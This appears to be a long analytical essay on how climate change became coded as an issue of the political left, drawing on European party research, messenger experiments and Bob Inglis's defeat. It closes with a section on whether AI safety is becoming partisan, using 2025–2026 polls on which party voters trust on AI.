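Meguid argues that a large party can hurt its main rival by strengthening a niche party. When a conservative party attacks the greens, it keeps them in the news, and most of the votes the greens gain will probably come from the social democrats. So a conservative party might oppose climate policy for tactical reasons, even if its leaders accept the science.

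European parties seldom tested this. Grant and Tilley (2018), in *Fertile soil*, point out that in the period Meguid studied, there was no case of the main centre-left and centre-right parties both opposing the greens. They then tested her theory on 347 elections in 32 countries between 1970 and 2015, and found that the effect of adopting green policies depended on how many elections the green party had already fought. Their estimate of the effect on the green vote, in percentage points, was roughly:

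−1.38 + 0.44 × (number of elections the greens have contested)

If a large party adopted the issue at the greens' first election, it would reduce their vote share by about 0.9 percentage points. By their sixth election, the same move would raise it by about 1.3 points, because it would mostly remind voters of an issue the greens already owned. These effects are large, since greens averaged only 3.8% of the vote in the elections they contested. But the estimates rely on a crude measure of party strategy. Following Meguid, the researchers counted praise for free markets or farmers in a manifesto as opposition to the greens, so a party could count as an opponent without mentioning the climate.

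Tarik Abou-Chadi studied 521 manifestos from 16 Western European countries between 1980 and 2011 to see how large parties responded to the success of green parties. When greens had done better at the previous election, large parties gave the environment less space in their next manifesto, and parties further to the right reduced it most. Their position, measured by how far they favoured environmental protection over industrial productivity, did not reliably change. Large parties had good reason to say less about the environment, since in six countries 42% of the people who ranked it among the two most important problems thought a green party was the most competent to deal with it. Among people who ranked immigration that highly, only 16% thought the same of a radical right party.

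*Going green* (Spoon, Hobolt and De Vries, 2014) studied party manifestos in 19 countries from 1980 to 2010 and reached a partly contrary conclusion. It found that other parties talked more about the environment when greens threatened to take their votes.

The studies differ mainly in what they compare. Abou-Chadi's result is somewhat more convincing because he compared each party only with itself at other elections. In a comparison between countries, the one whose people care more about nature will probably have both a larger green party and greener manifestos from its other parties, even if neither causes the other. A wave of public concern could still raise the green vote and other parties' attention together within his comparison, but that would make the fall in attention he found harder to see.

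Neither account gives any sign that the success of green parties turned conservative parties against environmental protection. Depending on the account, conservatives responded by talking about the environment a little less or a little more. But both sets of manifestos end by 2011, and a manifesto can't show what a party's politicians or voters believe about climate science.

### Cameron's bid for green voters

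The British Conservatives tried to adopt the issue after David Cameron became their leader in December 2005. The party had lost three elections in a row, and he made the environment one of his main themes. Carter and Clements (2015), in *From 'greenest government ever' to 'get rid of all the green crap'*, describe his motives as mostly tactical. He wanted to change the party's image as the "nasty party" and attract supporters of the centrist Liberal Democrats. In a poll from February 2006, 37% of Liberal Democrat supporters wanted action on climate change to be a top government priority, compared with 24% of Conservatives.

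Cameron visited a Norwegian glacier to see the effects of warming and replaced the party's torch logo with an oak tree. He also joined the campaign group Friends of the Earth in calling for a climate change bill. His party fought the 2006 local elections under the slogan "Vote Blue, Go Green", which O'Hara (2009) says went "very much against everyone's intuitive assumptions" about Conservatives. Cameron tried to make environmentalism sound conservative by talking about stewardship and duties to future generations. On the eve of his first anniversary as leader, he told the environmental think tank Green Alliance that he could think of no better place to celebrate.

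The campaign improved the party's reputation on the environment. Voters had considered the Conservatives relatively weak on the issue, but by March 2010 they saw none of the three main parties as significantly better than the others. The campaign also put pressure on the Labour government, which passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 with Conservative support. Only three Conservative MPs voted against the bill at its third reading, although many abstained.

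Cameron had less success in changing what his own side believed. In a survey reported in 2008, a third of Conservative MPs questioned whether climate change existed or whether humans were causing it. Party managers put little pressure on MPs to vote for the climate bill, because they feared a rebellion would expose the split. The party's private polling also showed that its core supporters disliked the green message.

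The disagreement became public after the 2010 election, when the Conservatives formed a coalition with the Liberal Democrats. Cameron promised the "greenest government ever", but a Liberal Democrat ran the energy and climate ministry. In 2012, 101 Conservative MPs asked Cameron to cut subsidies for onshore wind farms. In 2013, he reportedly told officials to "get rid of all the green crap", meaning environmental charges on energy bills. A small 2014 survey of 57 Conservative MPs found that 10 regarded man-made climate change as propaganda with little evidence behind it, and another 30 thought the theory had not been conclusively proved.

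Some of this fits the theory that conservatives turn against an issue when a rival owns it. Carter and Clements think Conservative critics probably felt freer to attack climate policy once a Liberal Democrat was in charge of it, because their target was then a political opponent. But the government was also cutting spending, energy prices were rising, and many Conservatives disliked any policy that involved taxes, subsidies or the European Union. A third of Conservative MPs had doubts even when their own leader was the country's most visible advocate for climate action. His support seems to have kept them quiet for a few years without convincing them.

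### Does talking about climate win votes?

A conservative party might reasonably stay silent on climate if any attention to the issue only helped the greens. Norway's 2021 election is a good test of whether it does, because the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, published a major report in the middle of the campaign. Science Norway's *The party that wins this battle, wins the Norwegian national election* (2021) says the rural Centre Party had looked like the probable winner until then. The IPCC report put climate at the top of the agenda, and the Greens rose in the polls.

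Hesstvedt and Thesen's *Blessing or Curse?* used a panel of 15,000 voters, surveyed five times, to see which parties benefited from the report. The report clearly made climate more important to voters. More of them considered the Greens the best party on climate than any other, but the Greens lost their early gains before election day and finished with 3.9%, just below the 4% needed for a share of the seats that even out the national result. The Socialist Left and the Liberals had weaker reputations on climate, but both kept the support they gained after the report.

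Hesstvedt and Thesen think the Greens did worse because they were more of a niche party. Voters who became worried about climate could choose the Socialist Left or the Liberals, which also had more to offer on schools or taxes. This is plausible, but it relies on three small parties in one election, and other events in the campaign could have hurt the Greens.

The Liberals' success matters most here because they belonged to the right-wing bloc and had been governing with the Conservatives. A party on the right won votes on climate even though greens owned the issue. But the Liberals had campaigned on the environment for decades, so a conservative party that took up the issue mid-campaign would probably gain less.

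Green parties can also respond by broadening their appeal. According to the New Statesman (2026), the British Greens' leader, Zack Polanski, talks far less about carbon targets than about the cost of living and public services. If this continues, fewer voters may associate the Greens with climate. But those who still do will connect climate with a party that is more openly left-wing on economics, which could make it seem even more like an issue of the left.

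### What European voters believe

Fisher and colleagues used the European Social Survey, whose interviewers questioned random samples of people face to face in late 2016 and early 2017. They grouped voters by the type of party each had chosen at the last election.

| Voters for | Climate change is mainly or entirely human-made | Very or extremely worried |
|---|---|---|
| Green parties | 67% | 56% |
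| Social democratic parties | 49% | 38% |
| Christian parties | 45% | 34% |
| Conservative parties | 39% | 26% |
| Populist right parties | 35% | 20% |

Only 39% of conservative voters gave that answer, but the other 61% were not all sceptics. Respondents could also say that humans and nature both contributed, and many in every group did.

German social democratic and conservative voters were 10 points apart on the cause of warming. In the United States, the gap between Democrats and Republicans in Pew's polls has been at least 46 points since 2016. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the countries, because Americans who would vote for a green party in Germany usually vote Democratic, and those who would vote for the populist right usually vote Republican. But even Germany's green and populist-right voters, who are the most convinced and some of the least convinced, were 32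 points apart, which is less than the gap between the American parties.

The questions also differed. Pew did not offer an answer that blamed humans and nature equally, and a middle option can make a gap look smaller. This could explain some, but probably not all, of the difference between Europe and the United States.

Climate had still become a left-right issue in Western Europe. People's views on other issues, such as income equality and immigration, explained only about half of the link between being on the right and doubting that humans cause climate change. The remaining link was modest but reliable. If two people had the same views on those issues but were at opposite ends of a left-right scale from 0 to 10, the right-wing person's odds of choosing an answer that gave human causes a larger role would be about 40% lower. In 13 of the 15 Western European countries, beliefs about the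 cause differed significantly between left and right.

After the researchers controlled for left-right position and the other values, conservative voters and social democrats no longer differed reliably in their beliefs about what causes climate change, but conservative voters were still less worried about it. Egan's account of issue ownership would predict roughly this pattern, in which the groups differ more in their priorities than in their beliefs about the facts.

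In Central and Eastern Europe, left-right position did not predict beliefs about the cause of climate change in any of the six countries surveyed. People on the left were somewhat more worried, but differences between the parties' voters followed no consistent pattern across the region. Grant and Tilley found that green parties win fewer votes in formerly communist countries, even after allowing for lower incomes.

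This is some of the best cross-national evidence for the ownership theory. Where no strong green party has made climate a left-wing issue, the right is no more sceptical than the left about the cause of climate change. But "left" and "right" mean different things in countries where the left includes successors to the communist party, and the environment has generally mattered less in those countries' politics. Poland, where the Greens have never been important, also complicates the pattern. It seems to be the main reason why the link between left-right position and worry about climate change was as strong in the east as in the west once the researchers allowed for other values.

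A newer survey suggests that the divide outside the United States is still moderate. In the eight countries that Kotz and colleagues studied, clearly right-wing citizens scored 0.6 points lower than clearly left-wing ones on a seven-point scale of belief in human-caused climate change, and on average the right-wing group still leaned towards accepting the science.

### The radical right and the cost of climate policy

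European conservatives may look more accepting partly because many of the people most hostile to climate policy vote for other parties. In *Going against the Grain*, Dickson and Hobolt used language models to sort nearly half a million press releases by topic and to identify whether each one about the environment or energy supported or opposed climate policy. The releases came from 76 parties in nine Western European countries between 2010 and 2023.

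Radical right parties had paid the environment relatively little attention for most of that period. By the end of 2023, nearly one in six of their press releases was about it, a larger share than for any other type of party except the greens. They had also moved steadily towards opposing climate policy since 2014, while the other parties continued to support it or became more supportive.

Dickson and Hobolt call climate a "wedge issue", one that a party can use to separate its rivals from some of their own voters. Mainstream parties agree that even costly climate policies are necessary, but many of their voters do not. In the 2016 survey, only a minority of voters for each mainstream type of party supported higher taxes on fossil fuels. Subsidies for renewable energy had majority support everywhere, and outright opposition was highest among conservative voters, at 20%. People who object to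 a carbon tax may therefore be happy to pay for wind farms through general taxation, or may not notice that they are paying.

On this account, the radical right opposes climate policy because all the other parties support it, not only because the greens own the issue. It would have the same opportunity to oppose a policy that Christian democrats and social democrats agreed on without any greens. Most radical right politicians attack the cost and fairness of climate policies instead of denying the science. Dickson and Hobolt cite research which found that far-right members of the European Parliament do not generally deny that people are changing the climate.

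Mainstream conservative parties could lose some voters if they oppose climate policy and others, to the radical right, if they support it. Surveys in Germany in 2021 and Britain in 2023 asked people to choose between economic growth and fighting climate change. The German Christian Democrats and the British Conservatives each got nearly half of their support from people who put climate first. The vast majority of voters who moved from the Conservatives to the radical right between 2020 and 2023 were sceptical of climate policy, although many may have moved because of immigration or dissatisfaction with the government.

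The British Conservatives have since changed course. In October 2025, their leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which the party had helped to pass. Competition from Reform UK, a radical right party that was leading in the polls and campaigning against net zero targets, explains the timing better than the Greens' ownership of the issue, which went back decades.

### Comparing countries

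Five countries show how loosely conservative rejection follows green strength.

| Country | Who owns climate | Early conservative involvement | Conservative voters' views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | The Greens, who first entered parliament in 1983 | A government led by Christian Democrats set an emissions target in 1990 | **Science:** 45% of Christian-party voters across Western Europe say warming is mainly or entirely human-made. **Policy:** nearly half of Christian Democratic voters put climate before growth (2021) |
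| Britain | No clear owner among the main parties in 2010; the Greens were weak in general elections | Thatcher's speeches from 1988; Cameron's campaign from 2006 | **Science:** over two-fifths thought the effects of climate change were exaggerated (2013–14). **Policy:** nearly half put climate before growth (2023) |
| United States | The Democrats, by 29 points (2026) | Bush's promises in 1988; UN climate convention in 1992 | **Science:** 21% of Republicans say warming is mostly human-made (2026). **Policy:** 45% of conservative Republicans support regulating carbon dioxide (2025) |
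| Australia | Labor and a sizeable Green party | The conservative opposition promised to cut emissions at the 1990 election | **Science:** voters were divided by party by 2010. **Policy:** more opposed to carbon pricing than Labor voters |
| Poland | No strong green party | Communist rule until 1989 | **Science:** the right is no more doubtful than the left about the cause. **Policy:** the right is less worried, so probably less eager for action (2016–17) |

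The figures come from different questions and years, so we can't use them to rank the countries precisely. The German figure on science is also an average for similar parties across Western Europe. But the gap between Germany and the United States is too large for these problems to explain. German conservatives have faced one of the world's strongest green parties for forty years, yet they have rejected the science far less than Republicans have.

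One clear counterexample is enough to show that conservatives don't always reject the science when a green party owns the issue. It is much harder to show what does cause rejection, because the United States differs from Germany in its party system, fossil fuel production, media, religion and attitudes to government, and five countries are too few to separate that many causes. Early conservative involvement doesn't distinguish the countries very well, since politicians on the right took up climate at about the same time in four of the five. These cases also don't rule out the weaker claim that green ownership increases rejection where other conditions already favour it.

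Party systems are a promising explanation. In a country with several parties, a conservative who dislikes the Greens does not have to treat everyone who worries about climate as an opponent, because Christian democrats and liberals worry about it too. Conservative parties may also need the Greens as partners. Spoon (2019) notes in *Maybe it's easier to be green in 2019* that the two have governed together in the German state of Hesse. A party that hopes to form such a coalition has reason not to call its partner's main concern a hoax. If only two parties can realistically govern, each gains when the other is embarrassed, and sceptics and moderates have to share a party.

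This fits the finding, which Fisher and colleagues cite, that left-right polarisation over climate is especially strong in English-speaking countries. Britain, Australia and the United States all have electoral systems that favour two large parties or blocs. In Australia, the conservative Liberal Party removed its leader, Malcolm Turnbull, in 2009 after he supported a carbon trading scheme, even though the country has had a significant green party for decades. But English-speaking countries also share free-market traditions and some of the same media owners and think tanks, which could also explain the polarisation. New Zealand would be a useful test because it is English-speaking but has had proportional representation since 1996. If its conservatives are about as sceptical as Australia's, the voting system is probably not the main cause.

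Gore is harder to blame for the difference between American and European conservatives. No European politician has been so closely identified with climate across the continent, and some of the best-known advocates in government, such as Thatcher and Merkel, were conservatives. This probably made it harder to present concern about climate as a mark of the left. Yet a third of Conservative MPs in Britain doubted the science while Cameron was campaigning on climate, so having a conservative as the most prominent advocate was not enough to prevent doubt.

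Germany has more recently had its own partisan figure in Robert Habeck, a Green who was minister for the economy and climate from 2021 to 2025. Conservatives and the radical right attacked him fiercely over a 2023 law to phase out fossil fuel heating. The Greens lost votes in 2025, but majorities of every party's supporters still told the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung that climate protection was important. German voters seem to have been able to dislike Habeck and his heating law without deciding that climate change was unimportant, though he was in office for less than four years and Gore has been a target for more than thirty.

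## Can conservative messengers loosen the association with the left?

When Bob Inglis, a South Carolina Republican, first entered Congress in the 1990s, all he knew about climate change was that Al Gore wanted action on it. That "was the end of the inquiry for me", he recalled in The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change*. Trips to Antarctica and the Great Barrier Reef with the House Science Committee later helped change his mind.

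If many conservatives reacted to Gore as Inglis did, they should be more willing to accept climate science when they hear it from another conservative. Researchers can test this by changing the messenger and keeping the message the same. But if the conservative messenger is more persuasive, that could just mean that voters follow their own side, so a test of backlash also needs a version of the message with no politician attached.

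### Corrections and advertisements

The political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs tested different messengers on 1,338 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, and summarised the results in the political science blog The Monkey Cage (2018). Some participants read only an article in which Jim Inhofe dismissed climate science. The others also read a correction from scientists, Democrats or Republicans, with almost identical wording in each version.

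Republicans and independents responded best to the correction from a Republican. It raised their rating of how serious climate change is by as much as 15% more than the scientists' correction did. Even Democrats agreed with the science more when a Republican corrected Inhofe than when a Democrat did. But only about a fifth of the participants were Republicans, so fewer than 70 Republicans read each version.

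An earlier pilot with about 970 people shows more clearly what Republicans thought of each source. The table gives their average agreement with two statements, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Republicans who read | Climate change exists | Human activity affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial only | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Denial, then scientists | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Denial, then Democrats | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Denial, then Republicans | 7.6 | 6.2 |

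Hearing Republicans say that climate change exists raised agreement by 1.2 points over denial alone, the only gain larger than its margin of error. The Democrats' correction made almost no difference. This fits a backlash less well than the view that Republicans follow their own side, because a backlash should have pushed agreement below the level in the first row. But the participants had just read a leading Republican's view, so they had little reason to guess their party's position from what Democrats said. The pilot also used real quotations, so the wording differed between sources.

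Benegal and Scruggs think Republicans who accept climate science are persuasive because their position is unusual and politically risky. If so, each additional Republican who spoke up would be a little less striking than the one before, although enough of them would amount to a change in the party's position.

Matthew Goldberg and colleagues at Yale tested the idea in a field experiment in the summer of 2019. According to The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters, they showed online videos for a month in two competitive congressional districts, one near St Louis and one near Atlanta. The speakers were a retired air force general, an evangelical Christian academic, the Republican president of a centrist think tank and Inglis. The researchers randomly chose which zip codes would get the videos, then surveyed 1,600 people. Half of them lived in those zip codes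 and had received about seven videos on average.

| Share who said that | Republicans, without and with videos | Democrats, without and with videos |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | 33%, 40% | 87%, 93% |
| Humans cause it | 19%, 29% | 76%, 85% |
| It will harm future generations | 25%, 41% | not reported |

These are large effects for online advertising. Goldberg told BusinessLIVE (2021) that the main lesson was "that it works". The survey included 540 Republicans, which gives each difference among them a margin of error of about 8 points. The true margin is somewhat larger because the researchers assigned whole zip codes instead of individuals. The 7-point difference on whether warming is real could be due to chance, but the 16-point difference on future generations probably is not.

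The videos did little to narrow the partisan gap. The gap on whether humans cause global warming was 57 points without the videos and 56 with them, because Democrats became more convinced too. The researchers did not run the same videos with liberal speakers, so nobody knows how much of the effect came from having conservatives deliver the message. The content was also unusual. In one video, Inglis argued that the problem could be solved without bigger government, which could reassure people who doubt the science because they dislike the remedy.

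### When the messenger makes no difference

In *Boomerangs versus Javelins*, Jack Zhou (2016) found the opposite in a nationally representative sample of 478 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents in March 2014. Most participants read a paragraph that linked climate change to free markets, national security, poverty or preparing for natural disasters. A fictional politician, either a Republican former congressman or a Democrat, ended each paragraph with a call for public action. A control group read one sentence asking them to think about climate change as a political issue.

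All eight versions failed. People who read the messages were more opposed to government action than the control group, less willing to act themselves and more certain of their opinions. Using a Republican politician as the messenger didn't prevent this. The effects were two to three times as large among the third of participants most interested in politics, while those with little interest barely reacted.

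Zhou's results are a problem for the idea that the messenger's party causes the rejection. Republicans who follow politics seem to have recognised a call for climate action as the other side's position, whoever made it. However, if the nine groups were about equal in size, the control group had only about 53 people, and every comparison depended on them. Zhou also asked about climate action, not whether the planet is warming, so his results do not directly contradict the results on corrections.

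Rode and Ditto (2021), in *Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged?*, reviewed the experiments up to that point and suggested another way to reconcile them. A Republican endorsement seems to help when it concerns a specific policy, such as cap-and-trade, but does little for a general message about climate. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that ordinary voters supported climate policies from their own party, and interviews with four former members of Congress suggested that politicians do the same. Rode and Ditto's explanation is incomplete, because the corrections that worked in Benegal and Scruggs's study did not propose a policy. Rode and Ditto also stress that the results are inconsistent and that most attempts at persuasion achieve little.

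Experiments have also produced conflicting results on whether the wrong messenger does harm. In *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019) gave 1,850 people a message about the threat that climate change poses either to the environment or to national security. According to Rode and Ditto, the security message moved Republicans only when it came from Republicans, and it produced negative reactions when it came from a Democrat or a climate scientist. If Republicans react to scientists much as they do to Democrats, replacing politicians with neutral experts won't prevent those reactions.

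In *The Limited Effects of Partisan and Consensus Messaging in Correcting Science Misperceptions*, Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues found that support from people's own party did not make a correction more effective, while support from the opposing party made it less credible. These findings match what the backlash theory predicts and are nearly the reverse of the pilot results above, though the corrections covered Covid-19 and vaccines as well as climate.

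### The Pope's encyclical

Pope Francis looked like a promising messenger for conservatives because he shared their opposition to abortion and same-sex marriage, though many of them disagreed with him about immigration. In June 2015 he published *Laudato si'*, an encyclical (a formal letter on church teaching) that called action on climate change a moral duty.

*Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (Li, Hilgard and colleagues, 2016) used telephone surveys of 2,755 people, with extra interviews of Catholics, from the week before Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on climate change and the two weeks after it. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more concerned about climate change than liberals who had not. Conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than those who had not, and this was equally true of Catholics and non-Catholics. Conservative Catholics who had heard of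 the encyclical also considered the Pope less credible on climate change than those who had not.

The differences were small, and the encyclical may not have caused them. People with strong views on climate probably follow the news more closely, so they were more likely to hear about the encyclical. To check this, the researchers interviewed 602 people both before and after the release. The 175 who first heard of the encyclical between the two interviews did not become significantly more polarised on climate. The Pope's credibility still shifted in line with people's politics. So there is better evidence that conservatives lowered their opinion of the Pope as an authority on climate than that he made them more sceptical about climate change.

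Most people did not get the message directly from the Church. By mid-July, 40% of American Catholics knew of the encyclical, and 23% of those, or about 9% of all American Catholics, had heard about it at Mass. The rest relied on other sources, and conservatives among them could hear Rush Limbaugh and other radio hosts treat the Pope's criticism of capitalism as sympathy for Marxism. Two Catholic Republicans running for president, Jeb Bush and Rick Santorum, said the Pope should leave economic policy or science to others. The surveys therefore measured reactions to the Pope and his critics together.

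Other studies of the Pope's influence are slightly more encouraging. *The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis' Climate Change Edict*, by Jacobs, describes an experiment in which people who briefly saw his photograph were more likely to view climate change as a moral issue. Li and colleagues cite a survey in which American Catholics' concern appeared to have risen when he visited the country in autumn 2015, four months after the encyclical. YouGov found some immediate movement in opinion in June 2015, about as much as after a government report on rising temperatures that January, but the effect of that report had soon faded.

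Even in Italy, attaching the Pope's name to the case for a meat tax did not increase support for it. In the survey experiment reported in *Pope Francis, climate message, and meat tax*, his name had no effect on people who were Catholic mainly in name. The most religious participants supported the tax slightly less when the message came from the Pope than when they read the control text.

### Bob Inglis and the selection problem

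By 2010 Inglis was openly saying that climate change was real. In June of that year he lost the Republican primary runoff to Trey Gowdy, a prosecutor with Tea Party support, by 71% to 29%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Rep. Bob Inglis R of South Carolina*. Less than two years earlier Inglis had won the general election by 23 points.

Climate was only one of Inglis's problems. Kiplinger's *Next Incumbent to Go* called his vote for the 2008 bank bailout his biggest sin. It also listed his vote against George W. Bush's troop surge in Iraq, his support for climate legislation and his vote to reprimand a fellow South Carolina Republican who had shouted "You lie!" at Obama. The American Spectator's *Good-Bye, 'Bailout Bob' Inglis* noted with satisfaction that Gresham Barrett, another South Carolina Republican who had voted for the bailout, lost a runoff for governor on the same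 day by 65% to 35%. The bailout vote alone might have been enough to defeat Inglis.

Inglis gave more than one explanation for his defeat. He told The Christian Science Monitor that he had lost because he would not go along with conspiracy theories about Obama. In an interview quoted by the Society of Environmental Journalists, he said that his "most enduring heresy was just saying that climate change was real". He is not the best judge of why he lost, but other Republicans could easily have concluded from his defeat that acknowledging climate change could lose them an election.

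The way Inglis lost also illustrates a problem with relying on conservative messengers. When a conservative endorses climate action, some of the audience will change their view of climate, but others will decide that the speaker is less conservative than they thought. Fox News reported that Inglis had always scored well with conservative organisations, but that his challengers painted him as a liberal. Roll Call's *Gowdy Crushes Inglis in S.C. Runoff* (2010) likewise says that Gowdy won by presenting Inglis as a Washington insider who had strayed from conservative values.

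The second reaction can be perfectly reasonable. Suppose a voter thinks that nine in ten politicians who call themselves conservative really are. She expects 5% of the real conservatives to call for climate action, and half of the others. When one of these politicians does call for it, the chance that he is a real conservative drops from 90% to:

(0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 47%

If she expected 20% of real conservatives to call for action, the figure would drop only to 78%. The numbers are invented, but they show why speaking up is hardest for the first conservatives who do it. Each one who speaks up and keeps a conservative reputation makes it easier for the next, but few have an incentive to start. Newt Gingrich protected his reputation by disowning the advertisement he had made with Nancy Pelosi.

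Most experiments avoid this problem by telling participants that the speaker is a Republican, with nobody there to dispute it. Even then, Republicans may not trust the speaker much. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, Magistro, Debnath and colleagues (2025) showed 2,123 registered voters information about solar geoengineering, the cooling of the planet by methods such as putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. On a scale from 0 to 10, Republicans' trust in the speaker averaged 4.1 when the speaker was a Republican and 3.0 when the speaker was a Democrat. Democrats trusted Republican speakers slightly more than Republicans did, with an average of 4.5.

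The speakers were researchers and podcasters instead of politicians, and Republicans may give low ratings to anyone who talks about the climate. A Republican speaker did raise Republicans' support for geoengineering, from 3.5 to 3.9. But when Republicans were asked which policies they preferred, the speaker's party made almost no difference. Their most common choice was neither geoengineering nor cuts in emissions.

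Politicians who have left office have less to lose by speaking up. Inglis has spent much of his time since his defeat trying to persuade other Republicans, including through the videos that Goldberg and colleagues tested. But a former congressman can't vote for a bill or show that a Republican can support one and keep his seat.

### The newest tests

Recent experiments are much larger, and most compare messages instead of messengers. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of them changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, with about the same effect on Democrats and Republicans. None increased donations to environmental causes.

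Reinhart and Pobis (2026) report in *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* that statements of the scientific consensus had the largest effect on whether people believed the world had warmed. Voelkel compared such messages to physical therapy sessions, which have to be repeated, and said they "do not permanently fix the problem".

Similarly, *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* found no reliable difference between liberals and conservatives in how 11 approaches affected the climate beliefs of 51,224 people in 60 countries. Given these results, climate messages seem unlikely to backfire among conservatives in general, and Zhou's finding may apply only to some kinds of message or to the years around 2014. The results also make it less likely that a message designed for conservatives will persuade them much more than an ordinary one.

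A third large experiment, *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026), gives more support for tailored messages. It tested 17 ways of getting 31,324 Americans to campaign, donate or take political action on climate. The best stressed that people can succeed together and will feel good about it, and raised advocacy by up to 10 points. Appeals to purity and sanctity, values that matter more to conservatives, were also among the most effective.

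The evidence on messengers themselves is still thin. *Counteracting climate denial*, a systematic review, found only three studies of trusted sources. Conservative politicians and military figures increased support for climate policy among conservative students, and a lecture by an evangelical climate scientist strengthened the beliefs of evangelical students. Among conservatives in general, military figures increased belief and concern but not support for policy. Because many conservatives already support some climate policies while doubting the science, changing their beliefs may not change their policy support much.

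These studies also don't show that the effects last. Goldberg and colleagues did not measure how long their effects lasted, and researchers in most experiments question people within minutes of the message. A month of advertisements is also brief compared with the years of conservative radio and television about climate change that many Republicans have heard and watched.

### Changing minds without changing owners

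Nearly all of this research measures what participants themselves believe or support. Very little of it measures which party they associate with climate change, or what they would assume about someone who worries about it. A Republican could watch a retired general talk about flooded air bases, decide that warming is a serious threat, and still think of climate as the Democrats' issue.

Individual messengers probably can't do much about the left's ownership of climate change, since even whole parties struggle to take an issue from a rival. David Cameron made some progress in Britain, but he could use his party's campaigns. A joint endorsement by both parties avoided polarisation in Merkley and Stecula's experiment, but a few retired Republicans can't give an endorsement on their party's behalf.

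Conservative messengers may have a better chance of weakening left-coding, the assumption that someone who worries about climate change is on the left. Goldberg said his results indicate that climate change "isn't something only extremely liberal folks care about", but the published results cover viewers' own beliefs, not who they thought cared about the problem. Researchers could ask people in the zip codes with and without advertisements which party comes to mind first on climate change, and how a neighbour who worries about it probably votes. If only the second answer changed, the Democrats would still own the issue, but a Republican could worry about the climate without seeming to have changed sides.

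## Is AI safety becoming the issue of one political camp?

Conservatives who speak up about climate change are working against an association with the left that formed decades ago. AI safety may still have no such association with one political camp. In the autumn of 2026, many American voters trusted neither party on AI, and majorities in both parties wanted more regulation. But Democrats had become clearly more worried about AI than Republicans, whereas a few years earlier Republicans had been more worried.

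### Which party voters trust on AI

In May 2025, YouGov (2025) asked Americans which party did a better job on each of 20 issues. Most Democrats preferred their own party on every issue except AI, where 44% did. Most Republicans preferred their own party on all 20. When YouGov asked about 27 issues that December, fewer than half of each group chose their own party on AI (41% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans), the lowest figure for each party on any issue.

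Several pollsters have since asked similar questions, including Fox News (2026), Quinnipiac University (*Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, 2026) and the left-leaning Navigator Research (*Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling*, 2026). *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a *New York Times*/Siena poll, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports one by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago.

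| Date | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, both or unsure (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | YouGov | 18% | 20% | 63% |
| April 2026 | Fox News | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| Mid-September 2026 | *New York Times*/Siena (Rothschild) | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Late September 2026 | AP-NORC (Labow) | 23% | 21% | 56% |
| Late September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| Early October 2026 | Navigator Research | 32% | 23% | 44% |

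AI was the only issue on which Republicans led in the *New York Times*/Siena poll. In Quinnipiac's poll, published two weeks later, Democrats led on AI by 13 points, which tied with their lead on the cost of living as their second largest. Opinion probably did not move that far in two weeks. Many people have no settled view, so their answers depend on how the pollster asks and how hard the interviewer presses them to choose.

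It seems more likely than not that Democrats have a small lead on AI. Even *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from Rasmussen Reports, whose results tend to favour Republicans, found a significant Democratic advantage in September. But Democrats were leading on nearly every issue that autumn, so some of this lead may have had little to do with AI. In a Fox News poll, they led by only 5 points on AI, compared with 29 on climate.

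All of these questions measure competence ownership, and they are about AI rather than AI safety. A voter who trusts Republicans on AI may think they will control it better, or may want the country to build it faster. None of the pollsters asked which party first comes to mind when people think of the dangers of AI, and a theory about left-coding can't be tested without that question.

### How far apart the voters are

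In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021.

More recent polls differ a great deal by question. The table draws on those already mentioned and four others:

- Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)
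- YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)
- *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters
- a poll by the AI Policy Institute, reported in Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026)

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't build advanced AI until it is controllable (Tech.co) | 84% | 83% | 1 |
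| Safety matters more than innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| There should be more regulation (Navigator Research) | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |

The last two gaps are far smaller than today's gap on climate, but about as wide as Gallup's average gap on climate in the years before Gore's film. The questions are too different for an exact comparison. AI safety looks nonpartisan only on the questions at the top of the table.

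Some of those questions come from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, and none mentions costs. The institute found that 72% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans supported mandatory safety tests before release. When it asked about a formal government review before release, support was 76% among Democrats and 64% among Republicans, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* Mentioning the government may have reduced Republican support, as solution aversion would predict, though other differences in wording could also explain the gap.

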